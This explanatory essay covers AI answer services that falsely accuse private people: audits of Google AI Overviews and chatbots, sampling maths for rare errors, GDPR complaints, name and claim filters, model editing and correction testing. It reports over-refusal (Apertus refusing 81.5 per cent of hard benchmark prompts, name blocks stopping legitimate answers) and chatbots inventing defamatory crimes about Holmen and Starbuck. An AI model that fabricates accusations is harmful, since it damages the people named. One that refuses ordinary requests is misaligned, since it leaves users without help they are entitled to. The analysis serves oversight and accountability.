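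The Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5, an openly released family of language models, tested it for false claims about private people before release. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of test. In one, testers used a pair of prompts to lead the model into describing a lawsuit that did not exist. In the other, they asked about real private people to see whether the model would give enough correct details to identify someone and then get facts about that person's life wrong. They ran both tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

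The models usually passed both tests, except for the invented lawsuit in Serbian. When a model did describe someone, it added a disclaimer or wrote something that readers could not reasonably connect with a real person.

The developers give no figures for this test, so "the vast majority" of refusals could mean 19 out of 20 or 990 out of 1,000. The sample size matters because even 20 tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 14 per cent.

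The refusals may also come from general caution. On a benchmark that checks whether models refuse too much, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6 per cent of the hard prompts at an early stage of fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent in its released form. Models should refuse some of those prompts, so only the increase means much. A model that refuses this readily will do well on a defamation test but be no help to a householder who asks about a builder's real conviction.

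Tests before release are also limited for a service that uses retrieval, because its answers depend on web pages that may not exist yet. A model that passes in March can mix up two people in June, after a newspaper reports on a trial, so somebody has to keep checking the live service.

### The Washington University audit

Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis audited live AI Overviews from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Every day their software collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States, in 19 categories from sports to law. It entered each search in a browser with no history and saved any overview along with the pages it cited. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7 per cent) produced an overview.

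A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into atomic claims and compared each with the full text of every page its overview cited, producing 98,020 verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
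| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | The text retrieved does not address the claim | 7.0% |

The audit's summary combines the categories "ambiguous" and "incorrect" and reports that 4.1 per cent of claims conflicted with their sources. For example, one overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would only loop around the Moon.

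Two people checked by hand 1,379 claims that the software had extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 were faulty, but the software had missed 273 other facts, so roughly one fact in six was left out of the comparison. They then reviewed 100 of the software's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In both disagreements, the software had overstated the support for a claim it had labeled as supported. The reviewers agreed with all 60 of the ambiguous, incorrect and omitted verdicts.

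That is a good result from a small sample. One of the 20 "clear" verdicts was wrong. At that rate, about 4,000 of the 83,000 "clear" verdicts would be wrong, although some of those claims might still have vague support.

Other problems probably made the overviews look worse than they were. The software did not read pages on social platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to 5.3 per cent. In the climate category, only 48 per cent of claims had support, mainly because weather pages had changed by the time the software saved them. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their combined figure for incorrect and omitted claims as an upper limit.

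### The Oumi analysis

The AI company Oumi instead tested, for *The New York Times*, whether Google's AI Overviews answer questions correctly. It used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 per cent.

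The press also reported that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37 to 56 per cent. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, shows that these figures come from only 158 questions, for which the company had usable overviews and sources in both rounds. They are also shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones. Among correct answers alone, the share without full support rose from about 42 to 60 per cent. The increase is too large to blame on chance, and a larger set of 1,609 overviews from the second round gives a similar figure of 57 per cent.

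Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version that Google made. His reply addresses the objection about wrong answers fairly well, but not the one about the choice of questions. OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had failed, so SimpleQA is harder than ordinary searches.

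Another objection is that AI models did the judging. GPT-5 assessed whether answers were correct, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, assessed whether the sources supported them. Webb reports that a person checked HallOumi++'s work on 25 accurate overviews and found an error rate of about 3 per cent at most. Other AI judges agree with people well enough for this sort of work, but 25 overviews are too few to establish HallOumi++'s error rate precisely.

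### Why the audits disagree

Three audits of AI Overviews differ widely on how many claims are supported. One is a health study by Agnoli and colleagues, who sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 and corrected their result for the verifier's known errors.

| Audit | Type of question | What the claim had to match | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of any page cited in the overview | 89% |
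| Webb | Short factual questions | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | A page cited for that statement | 57% |

The difference shown in the third column probably explains much of the gap between the Washington and Oumi results. If the evidence for a claim is two paragraphs below the passage that Google's link highlights, the Washington audit counts the claim as supported and Oumi's does not. Oumi's test is closer to what a hurried reader would find, while the Washington audit comes closer to measuring whether the software invented something.

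Results also depend on the questions tested. In the Washington audit, 95 per cent of the claims in health overviews had support. Agnoli and colleagues used much longer questions, with a median of 31 words, and got an overview for 96.4 per cent of them, compared with about a quarter of the Washington audit's health searches. A company that reported only how its overviews did on trending searches would make them look better at answering a worried parent's detailed question than they are.

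### From a benchmark to billions of searches

Several news reports multiplied Oumi's 9 per cent error rate by Google's search traffic to estimate the number of wrong answers. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that half of Google's five trillion yearly searches show an overview and estimated 616 million wrong answers a day. The Indian Express reported tens of millions an hour.

These figures overstate what Oumi measured. If overviews appear in 13.7 per cent of searches, as in the Washington audit, rather than 50 per cent, Chandler's result falls to about 170 million wrong answers a day, or 7 million an hour. Even that assumes that everyday searches produce wrong answers as often as Oumi's questions, which were chosen for their difficulty, and nobody has tested this. The real number is unknown, though it could still be very large.

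Most of these errors would also not harm anyone's reputation. In one of Oumi's examples, an overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986.

### Chatbots on news and elections

The best-known audit of chatbots comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them.

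The 45 per cent figure covers answers with significant problems of any kind, not just false answers. Problems with sources were the most common: 31 per cent of answers had significant problems with sources, and 20 per cent had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had a significant problem in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sources, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three chatbots. The chatbots refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the wider set.

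The broadcasters asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' journalism where possible, which few users do, and their own staff then judged the answers. They had an interest in the outcome, but they also knew the subject better than most reviewers would. The results are also old, because the answers date from May and June 2025. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent.

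The EBU was still citing the 45 per cent figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the study and got similar results.

In the summer of 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The answers were generally right, but some changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football tournament, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. An audit that asked each question only once would have missed these changes.

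Two audits before the US elections of November 2026 show how much the result depends on the questions and the scoring. The evaluation company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 40 per cent of answers, while the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1 per cent. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency that publicised Forum AI's figure did not report how many questions the company had asked or how it had scored the answers.

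### The missing measurement

None of these audits measures how often answer services falsely accuse private people. The Washington audit used trending searches, more than half of them about sports, and a small-town solicitor's name will almost never trend. SimpleQA contains factual questions with one agreed answer each. The broadcasters asked about public figures such as Elon Musk and Viktor Orbán.

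The election tests came a little closer. Forum AI found that Claude had described Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, as a former school superintendent, a post someone else had held. The same kind of mistake lost Ashley MacIsaac a concert, though this one was harmless. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors* describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeated a false claim of sexual misconduct against a candidate in Texas. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the same tools cited the fact-checks. But NewsGuard chose a falsehood that was already circulating, so its test doesn't measure how often such errors happen, and fact-checkers are unlikely to debunk rumours about private individuals such as a dentist.

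Running the existing audits on private names would not be enough, because they mostly compare an answer with its sources. If an answer about the fiddler MacIsaac included another MacIsaac's convictions, the Washington audit's method could label them "clear".

### How many clean answers are enough?

Serious harm may be so rare that an ordinary sample misses it. Suppose a service makes a false accusation in a share *p* of its answers. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *n* × *p* is about 3. So a company that checks *n* random answers and finds no false accusation can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

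The last column of this table applies that limit to the 1.9 billion AI Overviews a day in the earlier illustration.

| Random answers checked, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | False accusations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 19,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,900 |

Finding no false accusations in 3,000 answers, more than the broadcasters rated, would therefore be compatible with nearly two million false accusations a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need to check about 3 million answers and find none. At 30 seconds each, that is 25,000 hours of reading, or a year's work for 12 to 13 people. Google could easily afford this once, but repeating it for every language and every new model would be harder, and a result for the old model may not hold for its replacement.

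The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every false accusation. If they catch only 80 per cent, the company needs 3.75 million clean checks for the same assurance.

### Looking where the accusations are

A company can learn much more from the same effort by checking more of the answers that could do serious harm. In stratified sampling, it divides the answers into groups, samples each group at a different rate and weights the results by group size. One group could contain answers in which a filter finds both a named person and an allegation.

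In the earlier illustration, one overview in 1,000 accuses an identifiable person, and 1 per cent of those accusations are false. A random sample of 3,000 overviews would contain about three accusations, probably all true. If the company instead sampled 3,000 accusations, it would expect to find about 30 false ones. Checking them at five minutes each would take 250 hours. The company could then estimate that between about 0.6 and 1.4 per cent of accusations are false, or roughly 12,000 to 26,000 a day.

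This estimate leaves out whatever the filter misses. A sentence such as "she left the school after parents raised concerns" contains no obvious allegation, but it could end a teacher's career. If the company also checks 3,000 of the remaining answers and finds nothing wrong, the table shows that the remainder could still contain up to 1.9 million false accusations a day, a hundred times its estimate for the first group. The company would have to check 300,000 of the remaining answers and find nothing wrong to lower that limit to 19,000.

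An average rate also reveals little about any one person. If 500 overviews in a day falsely accuse the same woman, a random sample of 3,000 overviews has less than one chance in 1,000 of including any of them. A random sample of 3,000 overviews that accuse someone has a slightly better than even chance, but she may still not find out until someone tells her.

When a sample turns up errors, the company should group them by cause. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for hospitals. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for three kinds of summary, and staff occasionally notice missing information in each. They have to combine the reports to see that the model drops information from very long records. An answer service might likewise find a few mix-ups each in searches about musicians, doctors and builders,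 and recognise only after combining them that it confuses people whose names appear in court reports. The paper offers expert argument rather than experimental evidence, but a company could try the approach at little cost.

Reviewers still need a way to know the truth, so the company could recruit volunteers, ask the service about them and let them judge the answers, because they know whether they have ever been convicted of fraud. If none of 3,000 volunteers found a false accusation, the rate among people like them would probably be below one in 1,000 for the questions asked. Answers about the same person tend to share the same error, so asking ten questions about each volunteer would not amount to 30,000 independent tests. The company should include people who share a name with someone in the crime reports, as they are probably at greatest risk. People with something to hide would be less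 likely to volunteer, so the company would learn little from this test about how well the service handles true accusations.

### Who can see the answers?

Outsiders see only the answers to their own questions, and even those are hard to collect. The Washington researchers disguised their software as an ordinary browser and retried a search up to 20 times when Google asked for proof that the user was human. Oumi also had to get around Google's detection of automated searches. The Washington researchers searched from one location in Virginia with no search history, so they could not see how answers vary between countries or with personalisation.

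Some auditors instead use software to send questions directly to a model through a programming interface, but the answers may differ from those consumers see. After the non-profit's election audit, Anthropic objected that some of Claude's protections might have been inactive because part of the testing used such an interface. The auditors replied that they had compared both methods and found similar results, according to Infobae.

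A bigger difficulty is that outsiders don't know how often people ask each question, which affects even simple averages. The share of searches with an overview was 13.7 per cent when Xu and colleagues counted a search every time it trended, and 16.0 per cent when they counted each distinct search once.

The company can answer such questions from its logs, which record what people asked and what the service replied. Only someone with those logs can draw a random sample of the answers people saw, so outsiders mostly cannot do the calculations above. Xu and colleagues ask companies to provide interfaces built for auditing, or to share data with independent researchers under formal agreements. They also want companies to publish performance targets for each subject.

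The logs contain private information about the people who search as well as the people they search for. A woman who asks whether her new partner has a conviction for assault may be in danger if he learns that she asked. Sampling searches that pair a name with an allegation would select searches like hers. Removing her account details might not hide her identity if the question mentions her street or her children's school.

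A company could reduce the privacy risk by giving reviewers only the answer and its sources, without the question, and deleting the sample after a fixed period. That would work for most search summaries. In a long chat, though, the answer may repeat what the user wrote, and a reviewer who cannot read the earlier messages may not know who "he" is.

Independent auditors could work inside the company's systems under the same restrictions and take away only counts, such as how many of 3,000 accusations were false. They would have to choose the sample themselves. If the company chose it, or wrote the filter without letting them test the answers it excluded, the auditors' error rate could be accurate for the answers they checked but not for all the answers the audit was meant to cover.

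## Can a reported falsehood be kept from returning?

An audit can estimate how often a service makes false accusations, but someone who has found one about themselves wants that accusation to stop. Deleting the answer rarely stops it, because the service writes a new answer for the next person who asks and may repeat the accusation in other words. The company therefore has to change whatever led the system to make the accusation, then test whether the change worked.

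### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, according to the complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him. Yet the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the gap between the boys' ages was close to the real one. Holmen was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

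Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR, the European data protection law. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune the model (train it further) until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine.

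By then ChatGPT had stopped accusing Holmen. noyb links the change to an update that let the chatbot search the web when asked about a person, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. If that is right, the accusations stopped because the chatbot could draw on web pages, and nobody corrected anything about Holmen. It might still invent a story if it answered without searching.

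It is unclear why ChatGPT wrote the story. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting the name with a murder, so a mix-up with a namesake seems unlikely. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and those messages could have supplied some of the correct details or influenced the answer, but noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation. noyb said the false story also came up in other accounts but showed no evidence, and The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

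That failure proves little, because ChatGPT had changed in the meantime and even an unchanged model may produce a given falsehood only occasionally. The missing conversation is a more serious gap, though the regulator may be able to read it, since noyb's complaint includes a link that is blacked out only in the public version.

The case was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, according to noyb. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads it, because European rules usually give such cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reports that OpenAI made its Irish company the provider of ChatGPT in most of Europe from February 2024. noyb had argued that Norway could decide the case itself because the Dublin office employed mainly sales staff and had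 no real control over the model.

### Rectification and erasure

The GDPR also gives individuals rights they can use directly against a company. The right to rectification lets them require the company to correct inaccurate data about them. The right to erasure lets them require it to delete data in certain circumstances, though not where the data is necessary for freedom of expression. Someone who disputes the accuracy of data can also have the company restrict use of the data while it checks.

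These rights work well for a database. A bank with the wrong birth date for a customer can overwrite one field, but a language model has no such field. In an earlier complaint against OpenAI, filed in Austria in April 2024, noyb objected that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. According to Jobs & Hire's *ChatGPT Faces Another EU Privacy Complaint After Failing to Correct Misinformation* (2024), OpenAI replied that a correction was technically infeasible and offered to filter or block data for certain prompts, such as the complainant's name. For a public figure, this could also block accurate information.

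noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement, then decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. By January 2025 the Irish regulator was handling it. The case was also still pending in October 2026, according to noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*.

Without a ruling in either case, the best guidance comes from a taskforce of European data protection regulators, which said in May 2024 that the accuracy rule applies to ChatGPT's answers and that technical difficulty does not excuse a company from following it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the regulators accept output filtering as a measure, but calls it an open question whether a filter can satisfy the rule if the model stays the same. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, thinks it cannot, arguing that companies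 may not hide false information from users while still processing it internally.

Holmen's case shows a difficulty with Sardeli's view. The model probably had almost no information about him and generated a story that fitted the question, in which case it contained no false record to correct or erase. For Holmen, a filter that worked in every version of the product would be as good as a corrected model.

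### Reporting a false answer

People often learn about a false answer describing them from someone else, and they may be unable to reproduce it. Whoever sees the answer first should save its exact text, the question, the date, the product and any links.

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a form that anyone can use, with or without an account. OpenAI asks applicants for links to specific chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity, but someone who learned of the answer from a colleague may not have a link. OpenAI weighs factors including the person's role in public life and the public interest, and says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to consider corrections in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

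Google has a "Report legal issue" menu item below each Gemini answer and a request form in its help centre. The menu is convenient for a reader who has the chat open, but the person accused in the answer usually doesn't. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that people may have the right to ask for corrections under laws such as the GDPR. Anthropic asks for screenshots or details of the answer, the prompt, or the web addresses it referred to. The tracking site ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Anthropic promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data but warns that this may not always be possible.

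Meta's form is hard to find. In *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, Saltman counts nine steps and three pop-ups to reach it. The form has a single option, for people concerned that a Meta AI answer contains their personal information, and none for deleting anything. Saltman writes for a company that sells software for deleting posts, but documents each step with screenshots.

These pages contain no promise to check whether a fix worked, and an honest applicant could fail to meet OpenAI's rule on evidence. A dentist whom ChatGPT falsely accuses of fraud may struggle to prove that no court convicted her. A reviewer can instead look for a reliable source that supports the accusation and identifies her, without investigating her life. This is close to the comparison that the Munich judges expected of Google after a complaint. If there is no such source, the company should stop making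 the claim.

A reviewer needs more evidence when a source exists and the applicant disputes it. A firm denial is not enough, because a builder who really was convicted of fraud might also fill in the form. Court records can settle some of these cases. While the reviewer checks, the service could withhold the accusation for a short, fixed period if the applicant is a private person. If it did the same for every minister who complained, ministers could suppress true reports just before an election.

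### Nearly nine months of repetition

The complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025) contains the fullest account of a failed fix. It presents only one side, and no court tested it, but it includes many screenshots.

On 5 August 2024, an X user posted an answer from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, that placed the commentator Robby Starbuck at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck was in Tennessee that day and had never been charged with a crime. His lawyers wrote to Meta the same day the answer was posted. A lawyer for Meta replied that an investigation was under way, but Starbuck's side also received an email from Facebook's support address with instructions to contact whoever had posted the content. That is the usual advice for a complaint about another user's post, but Meta's own software had written this text.

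On 23 August, Meta's lawyer said that the company had made "enhancements" and considered the matter closed. Meta then released a new version of its model. In December, according to Starbuck, a relative and a colleague of his received answers from Meta AI that placed him at the riot, and the colleague's answer also said that he had faced a misdemeanour charge over it.

By April 2025, Meta AI was refusing typed questions that named Starbuck. When he instead asked who had received credit for changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, it named him, and in its next reply it repeated the accusation about the riot. The voice version still answered questions about him and added new claims, including that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct. Starbuck sued on 29 April 2025, nearly nine months after his first letter.

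Starbuck and Meta settled, and he became a consultant to the company on political bias and invented claims, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. Few people who complain about a chatbot could expect that outcome. If his account is accurate, Meta's fix failed because it worked only when a user typed his name into one version of the product.

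### Blocking a name or a claim

Name blocks were in use before Starbuck's case. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that by mid-2023 ChatGPT could not produce his name. The filter stopped the accusation but also kept ChatGPT from identifying him as the whistleblower.

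In late 2024, users found more names that made ChatGPT end the chat with an error message when they came up in any context. One was Jonathan Turley, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Ars Technica inferred that most of the blocks followed complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that the reasons are unknown, although one block apparently followed a GDPR deletion request from Guido Scorza.

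Blocking a name affects everybody who shares it, and hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer. While that name was blocked, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have had ChatGPT sort the class list. OpenAI lifted the block within about a week of users noticing it, and later called it a mistake by one of its tools. Outsiders could also exploit the filter. One engineer made ChatGPT stop without an obvious reason by putting the name in barely legible type inside an image. The blocks did not apply to OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products.

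Blocking a claim is more precise. Software checks whether any part of the draft answer implies the reported falsehood, for example that Starbuck took part in the riot. Because it examines the answer instead of the question, it could have caught the falsehood in the response to the indirect question about Walmart. It can also leave the rest of the answer intact, so users could still read about Hood's whistleblowing.

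Such a filter will miss some rewordings. In the earlier example, 5,000 people ask about a woman and five of them receive a false accusation against her. Hobbs and Hinson's verifier caught an average of 77 per cent of unsupported claims. A filter that caught repeats at that rate would let about one of the five through. A filter for a single known claim may do better, since the company can adjust it to that claim.

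A narrow filter also misses new false claims about the same person. A block on "took part in the riot" would not have stopped the claim that Starbuck had promoted Holocaust denial. After upholding a complaint, a company could therefore apply its strictest source requirement to every accusation against that person, and let a reviewer lift the restriction if a reliable source later reported misconduct.

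### Correcting what the software reads

If a service uses retrieval, the company can add a correction to the material that the model receives. For example, it could add a note that the convictions in certain court reports belong to another MacIsaac. This costs the company little, takes effect at once and does not require changing the model. It helps only when the software retrieves the note and links it to the right person, and even then the model can fail to use it.

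The wording of a correction also matters, because it can spread the accusation. Penley reports for Fox News that Google's Gemini, asked whether Starbuck had been accused of crimes, answered that he had, but that the accusations were mainly false claims generated by AI. The note should therefore instruct the model to omit the accusation rather than give it a denial to include in every biography.

Changing or excluding the source works best when the source is wrong. If the disgruntled customer deletes the post about the dentist, or the service excludes that page, the accusation loses its support. This would not have helped the Munich publishers, because the law firm's article was accurate, or Holmen, because noyb found no source. OpenAI points out that removing information from ChatGPT does not remove it from websites or search engines, so a person described falsely on a web page may have to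 contact several companies.

### Editing the model

Researchers have tried to correct facts inside the model. Model editing changes a small part of the model, or adds a small component, so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. This takes much less computation than retraining.

Early tests of edited models reported near-perfect results. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that these tests were too easy. As the edited model answered, the testers fed it the correct preceding words, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut each answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid any false statements that followed. Yang and colleagues instead let three small open models answer normally and had another model judge the answers. The table shows average success rates for up to six editing methods, with each edit made separately.

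| Test set | Older test | Normal answers | Normal answers, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit (questions the model had got wrong) | 95.6% | 38.9% | 35.1% |

Two editing methods failed almost completely and lowered the averages. ROME, one of the better methods, succeeded on 69.1 per cent of the QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b, but on only 57.0 per cent when the questions were reworded. Edits also interfered with one another. Average success fell to about 10 per cent after 1,000 consecutive edits to the same model, and a large company could receive that many complaints in a day.

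*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes edited models that state the new fact and then return to the old one later in the same answer. An edited model might write that Hood exposed a bribery scandal and, two sentences later, say that he went to prison for bribery. One explanation, from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), is that editing methods look for the smallest change that produces the desired words, and may find a shortcut that has little to do with their meaning.

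Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model instead of replacing it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tried six methods on three open models, then asked the models for the removed facts directly and through questions that required reasoning. For example, a model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality may still name the continent his country is in.

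One method of removing facts from a model reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy on those facts by 80.4 per cent on direct questions, but did not reduce it on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. In 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model, at least one type of indirect question revealed more of the removed facts than direct questions did.

Qian and colleagues also describe simple ways to recover removed facts. One is to choose each word with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, instead of always taking the most likely word. Another is to store the model's numbers less precisely, which companies often do to save money. The rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning made.

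These experiments concern facts that a model has learned, and they used models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, which may respond differently. Unlearning might help with a rumour that appears on many pages in the training data, but it is hard to see what it would remove in Holmen's case. For cases like his, training a model to respond that it has no information about a private person seems more promising, and would also help people who have never complained. For an individual complaint, a claim filter and a correction to the retrieved material are more practical than changing the model, because the company can add them within hours and keep them when it replaces the model.

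### How to test a correction

Asking the original question once more is a poor test of whether a reported falsehood has been removed. If the falsehood appears in one answer in 100, even ten new answers will all omit it about 90 per cent of the time.

The wording of the questions also has to vary. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used three language models to write 15 rewordings of each question about the removed facts, and found that some drew out an answer that the original question no longer did. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores each fact by its worst result across all the rewordings, and repeats the test after showing the model related questions and answers. Scoring by the worst result is the right standard for an accusation, because the person is still at risk if one wording in 50 brings it back.

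A company could write 50 test questions for each complaint it upholds. Some should name the person, and others should describe them by job or achievements, as Starbuck did. Some should assume the accusation is true ("Why did Holmen go to prison?"), and others should raise it late in a conversation. The company would ask each question five times in each of six languages on four versions of the product, such as the search summary, the chatbot with and without web search, and the voice feature. That makes 6,000 answers for each complaint (50 × 6 × 4 × 5). Testing in several languages matters because a safeguard can work in English and fail in Serbian, as the Apertus tests showed.

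Software would look for the accusation in each answer, and a person would read the flagged answers and a sample of the others. If none of the 6,000 answers contained the accusation, the true rate for such questions would probably be below one in 2,000. The real limit is somewhat higher, because five answers to the same question tend to resemble each other.

The test should also include questions about other people with the same name and about true facts from the complainant's life. A block on the name "David Mayer" would pass any test that checked only for the accusation, but these questions would show that it also stops legitimate answers.

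If writing and checking each answer cost 1 cent, the full test would cost $60. Testing the 1,900 complaints a day in the earlier illustration would cost at most $114,000 a day, if the company upheld them all. The company should then repeat a shorter version of the test whenever it changes the model, the search system or the filters. After a year, it would have about 690,000 corrections, and retesting each one with 200 answers would cost roughly $1.4 million per update. A small company could not afford this, but it would also have far fewer complaints.

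### Telling earlier readers

Fixing a chatbot's answers does not inform people who have already read the accusation. Under the GDPR, a company that corrects or erases personal data must tell each recipient of that data about the change, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In a heading of its complaint, noyb asks for notice to everyone who received the answer about Holmen, but under that heading it requests only a temporary limit on the use of his data. How the duty to inform recipients applies to chatbot users is unsettled.

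To send a correction to the people who saw a falsehood, the company needs a record of its answers as well as the questions. In the example of the 5,000 people who asked about a woman, only five saw the false accusation. With stored answers, the company could find those five. If it had kept only the questions, it would have to write to all 5,000, and 4,995 of them would learn of the accusation from the correction.

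Companies keep many of these records, but not for every user. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, and keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. It keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, but disconnects them from the user's account, so it could not use them to contact anyone. OpenAI removes temporary chats, and generally chats that users delete, within 30 days. If a complaint took a month to resolve, those chats would no longer be available to identify who had read the falsehood. Companies also cannot reach people who saw a screenshot or heard the accusation from a friend, as most of the band council in MacIsaac's case may have done.

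Keeping every chat longer would make it easier to notify users, but it would expose millions of private conversations for the sake of a few corrections. A company could keep a separate record of only the answers that accuse a named person, with a code for the account that received each one, and delete the record after perhaps a year. Even that record would be sensitive, because it would show which users had asked about which people's alleged crimes.

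The notice can endanger the person who receives it, for instance if the woman in the earlier example, who asked about her partner, shares a phone or an email account with him. Putting the correction in the original chat, where she would see it when she reopened the conversation, is safer than sending an email or showing an alert on a locked screen. The company should tell the complainant how many people it informed, but never who asked.

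Some readers would never reopen the chat, and others would already have acted on the answer. But an employer who learns within a week that an applicant was not the person in the court report may still have time to call the applicant back.
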